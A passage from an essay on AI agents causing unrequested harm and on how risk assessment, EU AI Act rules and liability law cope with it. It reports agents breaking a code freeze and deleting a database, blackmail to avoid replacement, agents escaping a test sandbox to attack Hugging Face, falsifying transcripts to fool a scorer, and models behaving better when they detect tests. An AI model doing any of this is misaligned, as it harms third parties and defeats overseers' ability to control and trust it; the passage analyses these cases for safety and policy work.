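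Summerfield and colleagues' final objection is to phrases such as "willing to" and "understand that they are scheming", though they allow that a functional use of such language may be reasonable. They liken a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to crime. The analogy is a good reason for caution in predicting what a model will do outside the scenario, but it matters less for sorting harms by cause. If a model playing a gangster emails a threat to a real person, that person has a real problem, and an investigator still has to explain why the model sent it. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the danger seriously.

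Later results suggest that developers can train this behaviour away, at least in the published scenario. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail throughout this evaluation. A small replication in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage, and found no harmful action in 48 runs. But it tested each of 16 combinations of conditions only three times, and a model that blackmails half the time would avoid blackmail in all three runs one time in eight. Some runs of the blackmail scenario also ended while the model was still deliberating.

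The models may have become more trustworthy in general, or they may have learned to behave well in a scenario that has been public since 2025. *Narration-of-Thought* argues that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic researchers explored a wider range of simulated workplaces and found agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. The researchers were searching for failures, so these cases don't show how common such behaviour is, but a perfect score on the blackmail test doesn't rule it out.

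### The deleted database at Replit

The first widely reported case from ordinary use is harder to classify than the blackmail. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. By Lemkin's account, the agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

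Nobody wanted the deletion, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it unacceptable. Lemkin had told the agent about the freeze, so it had the information that the act was forbidden. It is less clear whether it had information that the act would be harmful. The agent wrote afterwards that it had seen empty results and "panicked", so it may have treated the database as already empty. This explanation is weak evidence, because a language model explaining an error tends to write what a person might say in its place, whether or not that matches the cause.

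The agent probably did not delete the data as a means to an end. It seems to have been trying to fix a fault, and an empty database would not have helped. It would have had the same reason to run its command even if the data had been about to be lost anyway. The best reading is therefore that the agent chose to break the freeze and destroyed the data by mistake. Someone who puts less weight on the freeze could call this an ordinary software accident, because the product let an agent develop directly on live data. Replit responded by automatically separating development from live data, which protects customers on either reading.

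Lemkin also said that the agent had earlier filled a database with about 4,000 invented people, although he had told it repeatedly not to make up data. This looks more deliberate than the deletion because fake records have an obvious use: they can make a broken program appear to work. Still, all this comes from one user's posts about one project, and nobody can rerun the episode with the circumstances changed.

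### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is documented much more fully. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many contacted one another, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

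Three researchers from the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

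ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30 to 40% of its tasks the specified flaw doesn't give access to the flag. On 8 July one agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting there, and they had worked out how to obtain their flags without using the specified flaw.

The research paper on ExploitGym led the agents to believe that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, so they set out to fool the scorer rather than simply hand in the flags. Hundreds of agents joined projects to swap their targets for easier ones, falsify their transcripts or find out how the scorer worked. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE and had an unusually large budget, handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active.

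The agents were looking for clues and attacked Hugging Face to find records of earlier runs. About 700 of them had joined the attack by the afternoon of 11 July, and by the next morning they had copied private database records and private code. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the transcript check that worried the agents, so they could have received full marks for the flags they already had. The agents still chose to attack, even though they acted on a false belief, just as a burglar who breaks into a house to steal a painting has chosen to break in even if the owner has already sold it.

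### What the agents knew and why they joined

The instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw, and METR found many remarks in the transcripts showing that agents understood this. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts on this point and found no agent that had concluded the attack was a legitimate part of its task. This is evidence against the account in Fortune (2026), published a month before METR's findings, that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task.

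A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and refused to take part. Another, which had access to a stolen email account, asked the group whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would manipulate a real person. These exceptions show that the models could recognise a harm and change their behaviour because of it, but they rarely did. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, although a handful considered it.

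METR had an AI model classify why 100 agents joined the attack in its busiest hour, based on their reasoning. The model could assign each agent several reasons. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted a solution to their task or records of other runs, and 66 were interested in credentials or infrastructure that the group could share. Understanding the scorer seems to have been the main reason for about 60 of the 100.

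Ward and colleagues' test for intention suggests that the break-in was a means to an end, because most of these agents would have had little reason to attack if they had already been given the scorer's code. PHASEONE's behavior provides some support for this. It had hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the practice targets, and it appeared to lose interest when other agents found no connection. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

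Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This fits the same explanation, since the agents were trying to get access and information, and wrecking the servers would not have helped. They used unauthorised access as a means, and the cleanup it left for Hugging Face was a side effect.

The agents also tried to conceal what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries an agent had falsified. All the examples METR found were small, obvious trials, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer. Attempts to deceive people were rare. In one of the clearest, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description.

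Most of this evidence comes from what the agents wrote while working, which is an imperfect guide to why they acted. Summerfield and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers planted a hint to the right answer. Models often used the hint but mentioned it in their written reasoning only 20 to 30% of the time. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. METR warned that this model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and METR did not have time to check the 100 classifications in detail. The agents' actions are better evidence, and they match the reasons the agents gave. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of the agents' activity on the message board went into fooling the scorer.

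A commenter on a post that one of the investigators wrote for the blog Planned Obsolescence suggests a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating, hiding information or influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do it. This is probably right for many of the agents, but it still describes autonomous harm. The grid agent in the cost-target case was also just trying to meet its target.

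It also doesn't cover everything the agents did. Some ended their own runs early, with nothing to gain, so that others could learn how the scorer behaved. Many of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances, but one gave up a very large remaining budget after other agents urged it to. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained the models to cooperate with other agents in certain cases. The models may therefore have treated requests from other agents much like instructions from a user. This is the best alternative explanation for why so many joined the attack, and 25 of the 100 agents cited a direct assignment or a division of labour. It doesn't explain the behaviour of the agents that started the attack and handed out the assignments.

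### How far misconfiguration explains the harm

People at OpenAI made several errors that contributed to the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards in training since May. On 4 July their activity caused an outage, and OpenAI paused some tests, worked on the security problem and wiped the messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, and the agents had new message boards running a day later.

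OpenAI had also given many agents impossible tasks without realising it, and had switched off some of the usual protections to measure the models' hacking ability. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the guardrails on the company's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. METR could not confirm this because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from its inquiry.

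If the incident is read as a misconfiguration, these errors are the real cause, and the agents did what any capable system would do in a badly built test. This reading has a lot in its favour. Proper isolation would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents' goals were, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Engineers also know how to fix the test, whereas nobody can yet guarantee a model's behaviour by training it.

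But the errors explain how the agents reached Hugging Face better than they explain why the agents attacked it. A system with different tendencies could have reported that its task was impossible and stopped. The blackmail experiment offers some evidence that these tendencies matter. Later training reduced Claude's blackmail rate from 96% to zero in the same scenario, so the situation alone could not have produced the blackmail. This holds even if the newer models only learned to recognise the scenario, because that is also a difference between the models.

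OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The company has an interest in how people divide the blame, since a misaligned model draws attention away from staff who missed warnings. But admitting the misalignment also reflects badly on its main product, and METR's transcripts independently support the admission for the days METR examined.

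A human error made the attack possible, but the agents chose it. OpenAI could most easily have prevented it, since it could have stopped all of the agents. The attack was also partly structural, because no single agent's refusal was likely to stop it. One agent did refuse to take part, but this made no difference because hundreds of others carried on.

Misconfiguration explains more of an incident when it also hides the facts from the system. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests. The category of such a breach depends on what the model could tell about its target. If a test describes every target as a simulation but leaves a route to the real internet, a model may attack a real company believing that the company is part of the exercise. That would be a mistake, like the overloaded power line. If the model sees good evidence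 that the company is real and continues anyway, the breach is autonomous harm, even though the same configuration error made it possible.

METR notes that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, so OpenAI's set-up can't be the whole explanation for agents that organise themselves without permission. METR also refers to a UK AI Security Institute incident report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing. A year earlier, Summerfield and colleagues at the same institute had complained that researchers were staging the behaviour they hoped to find. Nobody staged the attack on Hugging Face, although the impossible tasks put the agents under pressure similar to that in such experiments.

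### The cases compared

The answers below describe how each harm came about. Whether any of these acts meets a legal definition is a separate matter.

| Case | Did a person want the harm? | Did the system have the facts? | Was the act a means? | Best rival reading | Likely category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail experiment, 2025 | No, and the victim was fictional | Yes | Probably, to avoid replacement or protect its goal | The model was acting out a story | Autonomous harm, in simulation |
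| Replit deletion, 2025 | No | It knew about the freeze, but perhaps not what the command would destroy | The data loss probably wasn't | An ordinary software accident | Mistake, after a forbidden act |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | No | Yes, in the transcripts that METR checked | Yes, mostly to learn about the scorer | Agents followed requests from other agents in a badly built test | Autonomous harm |
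| Falsified transcripts, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes, to prepare to fool the scorer | Small trials that deceived nobody | Attempted autonomous harm |
| Breaches in Anthropic's tests, 2026 | No | Depends on whether the model could tell that the target was real | Probably, as a step in the test | Misconfiguration hid the facts | Mistake or autonomous harm |

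## Why risk assessment and product safety rules fit the third category poorly

Most product safety work follows the same procedure. The maker lists the ways its product could hurt someone, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, changes the design until the remaining risk is acceptable, and then monitors the product in use. For a lift, the list might include a snapped cable and doors that close on a hand. If a cable breaks about once in 1,000 years of service, the maker can add a second cable strong enough to hold the cabin alone. If the cables break independently, the chance of both breaking in the same year is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Inspectors check the cables regularly in case the maker's estimate was wrong.

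Risk assessment works for lifts because a cable can fail in only a few ways, and engineers can measure how often it does. The cable also behaves the same whether or not an inspector is in the building, and it does nothing to stop an engineer from replacing it. An AI agent that chooses its own actions may differ in all these respects.

### Where the EU's AI Act puts an act nobody requested

The European Union's AI Act applies this procedure to "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components of the electricity supply. The utility's grid agent would probably count as high-risk. *Article 3* of the Act defines risk as the combination of the "probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that ...". A system's intended purpose is "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Reasonably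 foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems".

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, sets out a procedure based on these definitions. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. It must estimate the risks from that use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and evaluate any others that appear in data collected while the system is on the market. It must then reduce the risks until those that remain are acceptable. Before the system goes on sale, the provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

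Intended purpose and misuse are both kinds of use. In the cost-target case, the utility used the agent for its intended purpose, running the grid, and nobody used it to black out the town. The blackout therefore counts as a risk of ordinary use if the provider could reasonably have foreseen it, and so does the burnt-out line in the overload case. Article 9 thus groups the agent's choice with an equipment breakdown, much as the old category of "accident" did.

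The misuse clause could cover some variations. If the provider's instructions told utilities never to set a cost target without a rule protecting the supply, a manager who set one anyway would be misusing the agent in a foreseeable way. The clause also mentions other systems, including other AI systems, so it might cover an agent that joins an attack because other agents ask it to. Neither reading covers an agent that works out a harmful plan by itself while everyone follows the instructions.

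The legislators knew that AI systems pursue objectives, since their definition of an AI system refers to "varying levels of autonomy" and "explicit or implicit objectives". They still based the duties for high-risk systems on what people use a system for.

The law still covers autonomous harm, because a provider that could have foreseen the blackout must deal with it whatever its cause. The difficulty is that Article 9 prescribes much the same methods that work for lifts. Providers also have time before they must apply those methods, because recent amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

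### An open set of possible acts

A huge number of possible acts is manageable if the agent can affect only a few things. Suppose the grid agent controls 40 switches, each of which can be open or closed. Nobody can assess all 2⁴⁰ settings, more than a trillion, one by one. Engineers don't need to, because they can see that the worst setting leaves every switch open. They can fit a mechanical lock that keeps the hospital's line connected whatever the agent orders.

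Agents with general tools are harder to assess, because an agent that can write and run programs can create new ways to act. Before July 2026, someone assessing the risks of OpenAI's hacking test might have listed damage to the practice targets or an escape to the internet, but hardly anyone would have listed an attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents trying to learn about a transcript check that apparently didn't exist.

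Whether that attack was reasonably foreseeable depends on how detailed the description is. It was foreseeable that agents might break out of a test and attack another company, especially once OpenAI's agents had started setting up unauthorised message boards in May, but the actual sequence of events was not foreseeable. A provider defending itself after an incident will prefer the detailed description, and a regulator will prefer the general one.

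The general description seems fairer. The people who first warned about leaded petrol didn't name the exact injury either, but their warnings were reason enough for an experiment. However, a general description is less useful to engineers. A lift maker can guard against a snapped cable by adding another, but no single part prevents an agent from doing something harmful outside its test.

Assessors can avoid some of this problem by listing the accounts, machines and money an agent can reach, instead of what it might do. That list will be much shorter than a list of the agent's possible plans. This approach works as long as the limits on an agent's access hold, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already got past theirs.

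### Odds that depend on the safeguards

Sabotage is a strategic risk because a saboteur takes into account which power lines an engineer has reinforced, whereas a storm strikes regardless. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out how to divide a limited budget among several sites against each kind of risk. They found that the best policy against chance is to concentrate on the sites where protection does the most good, while the best policy against an adversary is to spread the protection so as to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

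An example with invented numbers shows why. Two routes carry power into a town, and one will fail this winter. The loss would be 100 if route A fails and 60 if route B fails. The utility has ten units of protection, and each unit reduces the loss on one route by 5. Route B crosses a windy ridge, so if weather causes the failure, there is a 90% chance that route B is the one that fails.

If all ten units go on B, losing B costs only 60 − 50 = 10, while losing A still costs 100. The expected loss from the weather is

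0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19

No other division does better against the weather, because each unit saves an average of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on B and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 on A. But an adversary who wants to do the most damage will see that A is unprotected and cut it, causing a loss of 100. The utility's best defence against this adversary is to put nine units on A and one on B. The loss is then 55 whichever route is cut, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing between them.

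| Protection | Expected loss from the weather | Loss if an adversary picks the route |
|---|---|---|
| All ten units on B | 19 | 100 |
| Two on A, eight on B | 27 | 90 |
| Nine on A, one on B | 55 | 55 |

The middle row is roughly the result of dividing the utility's protection in proportion to the expected losses, which are 10 for A and 54 for B without protection. Golany and colleagues note that proportional schemes are common in practice but match neither of the best policies. Here the proportional plan does worse against the weather than putting all ten units on B, and worse against the adversary than the nine-and-one plan.

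A utility may not know which kind of source it faces. Let *s* be the probability that an adversary picks the route. Starting from all ten units on B, each unit that the utility moves to A adds 4 to the expected loss from the weather and takes 5 off the loss from the adversary, up to nine units. Moving units is worthwhile if

5*s* > 4(1 − *s*)

which is true when *s* is more than 4/9, or about 44%. If the probability is lower, the utility should leave everything on B. In this example a compromise between the two plans never beats both of them, so the choice depends heavily on a probability that is very hard to estimate.

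An AI agent with a cost target isn't an adversary in this sense, because it isn't trying to cause a large loss. Planning for the worst case may therefore waste money. But the odds still aren't fixed. Suppose cutting either route would save the agent money, but the protection on B makes cutting it less profitable. The agent may then cut A, even though this hurts more people, and the town loses 100 just as it would to a saboteur. If cutting A saves nothing, the agent will leave it alone. The utility needs to know what the agent is trying to achieve, and it can't learn that from a record of past failures on the two routes.

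Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods developed for engineered systems are generally unjustified for terrorism. Terrorists seek information and research their options before deciding what to do, and the probabilities they act on may differ from the defender's. Similarly, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to defeat a transcript check that they wrongly believed existed. Someone who knew there was no check would have considered such an attack extremely unlikely.

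The calculation that made the lift safe can also go wrong. Suppose a utility passes every command through an automatic filter and then a human reviewer, and each of them misses one harmful command in 100. If their errors are independent, a harmful command that someone issues by mistake will get past both one time in 10,000. But suppose an agent can compare 10,000 harmful commands and predict which of them would get through. The chance that at least one would is

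1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The safeguards are as good as before, but the agent is searching for gaps in them instead of encountering one by chance.

### Tests that a system can recognise

An inspector who tests a lift assumes that it will work the same way after the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars violated this assumption. In 2015 American regulators announced that the cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. People wrote that software to cheat, but an AI system may learn to recognise tests without anyone wanting it to.

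A simple model shows how much this can distort a result. Let *h* be the rate at which a system does something harmful when it takes a situation to be real, and let *r* be the probability that it recognises a test. If it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one, testers will observe a rate of

*h*(1 − *r*)

Suppose a system does harm in 10% of real situations, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves safely in those. It will do harm in only 1% of tests. Running ten times as many tests makes the estimate of that 1% more precise, but doesn't bring it closer to the real rate of 10%.

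In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published evidence that such recognition affects actual test results. They had trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason before acting about a set of rules against covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking a restriction. In tests unlike those used in training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers varied this awareness and found that it made covert actions less frequent as it increased. They couldn't rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

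Later that month Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. By early 2026 the International AI Safety Report said it was increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Similarly, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the fictional executive far more often when it concluded that he was real.

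Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour, though. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test of hacking skill, and they attacked to deceive its scorer. They might have behaved better in ordinary work, with no scorer to deceive. An assessor therefore can't just add a safety margin on the assumption that a model will behave worse in real use than in testing.

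European regulators responded to the diesel scandal by measuring emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory. Article 9 also allows testing in real-world conditions. But a fully realistic test of an agent with access to a power grid would allow it to cause a real blackout. Testers can reduce the danger by replaying situations from past work, or by looking inside the model for signs that it has detected a test. Both methods make a good result more believable, but neither guarantees that the model did not detect the test.

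### Correction after the event

Regulators also rely on correcting problems after a product goes on sale, because no assessment catches everything. The AI Act defines a recall as getting a system back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it, and a withdrawal as stopping it from reaching the market. These measures suit a product that does harm slowly and doesn't react to them. Governments took about half a century to restrict lead in petrol, and the restrictions still worked.

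Agents can do harm faster than that. The attack on Hugging Face was over within days. OpenAI had earlier tried to correct the problem by wiping the agents' messages, but the agents organised again. A recall would have achieved little, since the models involved were already inside the company that made them.

Monitoring also depends on honest records. In the cost-target case, the agent logged an equipment fault, so the utility would probably send an electrician to check the switches and leave the agent running. Even with an accurate log, the blackout might not have to be reported. For critical infrastructure, Article 3 defines a serious incident as a "serious and irreversible disruption", and a blackout might not be irreversible if power could be restored the same night. It would count if it led to someone's death, such as that of a patient on a ventilator.

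Software is, however, much easier to withdraw than petrol or cars. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch off every copy within minutes, whereas a car maker has to persuade thousands of owners to visit a garage. But the company first has to know that something is wrong. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said AI companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. The company also loses the ability to switch off every copy if it publishes the model's weights or someone steals them, because copies can then run on machines it doesn't control.

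### Security rules for nuclear sites and aircraft

Regulators in some industries have planned for adversaries for decades. Operators of American nuclear power plants must be able to defeat the kind of attack that regulators tell them to expect, called the "design basis threat", which includes help from an insider. About every three years, a mock attack force tests each plant's guards.

Airlines strengthened their cockpit doors after the hijackings of September 2001. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used one of these doors to lock the captain out, then flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Many airlines then began requiring two people in the cockpit at all times. An insider can misuse a safeguard, as the co-pilot did, but regulators and airlines can adapt when that happens.

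Some of this experience applies to AI. A utility can limit what an agent can access, require a second approval for dangerous commands and pay testers to attack its defences. Shah and colleagues drew on the same tradition in proposing to treat an AI system as an untrusted insider.

At a nuclear plant or an airline, the adversary is a person, not the licensed product. Aviation authorities can certify an airliner by the ordinary procedure because it doesn't try to evade the rules, and they use separate rules for pilots and passengers. An AI agent that runs part of a power grid is both a product and an operator, so it needs both kinds of rule, though the rules for people don't fit it well either. Employers can check a person's past and threaten dismissal or prosecution, but a newly trained model has no employment history, and such threats may not deter it.

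The rule requiring two people in the cockpit shows the problem with copying such measures directly. It works because two people are unlikely to both want to crash the aircraft. Two copies of one model are much more likely to make the same choice, and nearly all the agents in the July incident were copies of a single model. A utility that wants a second approval should probably get it from a person, or at least from a different model.

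In other ways an AI system is easier to guard against than an employee. Unlike an airline with its pilots, a developer can read much of the system's reasoning, run the system through the same situation a thousand times, and search its internal activity for signs of deception.

The nuclear and aviation rules are good evidence that governments can regulate sources of harm that react to safeguards. But regulators had to add security rules to the ordinary product procedure, so these cases don't show that the procedure is enough on its own.

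### Loss of control in the EU's Code of Practice

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, have no single intended purpose, and the AI Act has separate rules for them. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for large-scale risks that are specific to the capabilities of such models, including risks to public health, safety or society as a whole. The definition doesn't depend on what anybody uses the model for, so it can include acts that no user requested. (Some American states have passed statutes of their own on advanced models.)

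According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), these duties currently apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). That included every leading model when the article appeared in July 2025.

The EU published its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) the same month, as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. According to CSET, its chapter on safety and security requires providers always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Because the chapter lists loss of control by name, a company that signs the code can't skip it on the grounds that no customer would ask for it.

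The commitment reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires signatories to adopt a safety framework, implement it and keep it up to date. They estimate how likely and how severe each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and assess it again. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, OpenAI and Anthropic have also committed to reassess risks after serious incidents and to report cyber incidents.

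The Code therefore adds a new hazard but keeps much the same assessment procedure. Assessors still need to estimate how likely loss of control is. They have no long record of past cases, and a model that recognises when it is being tested can distort the evidence they do have. Repeating the assessment helps, because the result can change when the model or its safeguards change. The Code also covers only very large-scale risks. A blackout in one town would be unlikely to qualify, so the cost-target case would mostly be left to Article 9.

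*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that they do.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and restrict or recall a model. A company with inadequate safety measures can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

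In late August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two groups. The first group covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

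The Commission depends heavily on companies to tell it about incidents. At the end of July its officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them before making their incidents public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). But by September the Commission had admitted that OpenAI never filed a required report about an earlier incident. According to Soares, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. In November Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press.

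It is also unclear how far the Act applies to a model that its developer is still testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a product enters the market or is put into service. He sees no consensus on what the AI Office can do about unreleased models. The Commission, however, says a provider's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

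Before the incidents, Pistillo (2025), writing for Apollo Research in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, identified four ways to read the Act as covering models a company uses only internally. He weighed these readings against possible exceptions, of which the one for scientific research is especially complex. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, applies the question to Hugging Face and warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because they use it only internally.

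The attack shows why it can be awkward to apply rules only after a model is released. Copies of an unreleased model and of one already on sale worked together on the same break-in. It would be odd if the law covered the conduct of only some of them, since the damage to Hugging Face didn't depend on which model a customer could buy. Europe's rules for cars can wait until a car is ready for sale because a prototype locked in a workshop can't reach the road by itself, but the unreleased model took part in a break-in before anyone could buy it.

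Even if the Act does apply, removing a model from the market may not prevent the next incident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has shut down the model and is using a different one. He suggested that regulators spell out which safeguards they may demand, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has fixed the problem. Such limits would apply whichever model the agents run on.

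The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in early November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A group of organisations and researchers, including Stuart Russell, has urged European leaders to go beyond questions and use all available powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The group also wants the EU to check companies' claims for itself, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare.

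Checking those claims will take staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain. The report judged the AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, citing unnamed sources. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research. On that theory, the Commission could act without deciding whether the agents chose to attack, because the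 breach would be the company's failure to assess what its agents might do.

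## Intent and liability when the system chose the act

A person who cut a town's power on a winter evening and then falsified the log would probably face criminal charges. In the cost-target case, the grid agent did both to keep the month's costs down, and a prosecutor might find nobody to charge.

Most serious crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have used as a template, ranks four such states: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The manager who set the cost target acted with purpose if she wanted the town to lose power, and with knowledge if she was practically certain that it would. She was reckless if she knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of a blackout and ignored it. She was negligent if the danger never occurred to her but should have. Negligence is enough for only a few serious crimes.

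The agent did plan the blackout, and proving this might be easier than proving what a human defendant wanted. As Gervais and Nay explain in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), courts usually infer intent from circumstantial evidence. Prosecutors rarely have a record like the transcripts in which the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote down their reasons. But a court can't convict an AI system, because the law doesn't recognise it as something that can be guilty. Gervais and Nay want the law to stay this way, since nobody can meaningfully punish, deter or shame a system.

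Charging the company raises the same problem. American courts convict companies by attributing to them what their employees did and knew, sometimes adding together the knowledge of several people. If no employee intended the blackout or knew it was coming, the court has no intent or knowledge to attribute to the company.

In the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents entered the company's servers on purpose, but apparently nobody at OpenAI meant them to. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. Even its offence of recklessly causing damage requires the access itself to be intentional.

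"Intent" has a wider meaning when victims sue for compensation. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, treats people who are substantially certain that their actions will cause a result as if they had wanted it. The engineer who is substantially certain that her dam will flood three farms intends the flooding in this sense, even though it is only a side effect of her plan. A lawyer and an AI researcher can therefore disagree about whether a harm was intended even when they agree on all the facts.

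### Matthias and Tigard on the responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He started from the principle that people are responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict what it will do. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine describes its behaviour in a manual. If the operator follows the manual and the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible, but an operator who ignores the manual becomes responsible instead.

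A machine that keeps learning in use upsets this arrangement because its behaviour comes to depend on experience that the manufacturer didn't supply and the operator can't inspect. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to hold either of them responsible for what such a machine did. He thought society would have to accept a gap in responsibility or give up learning machines, which he considered unrealistic.

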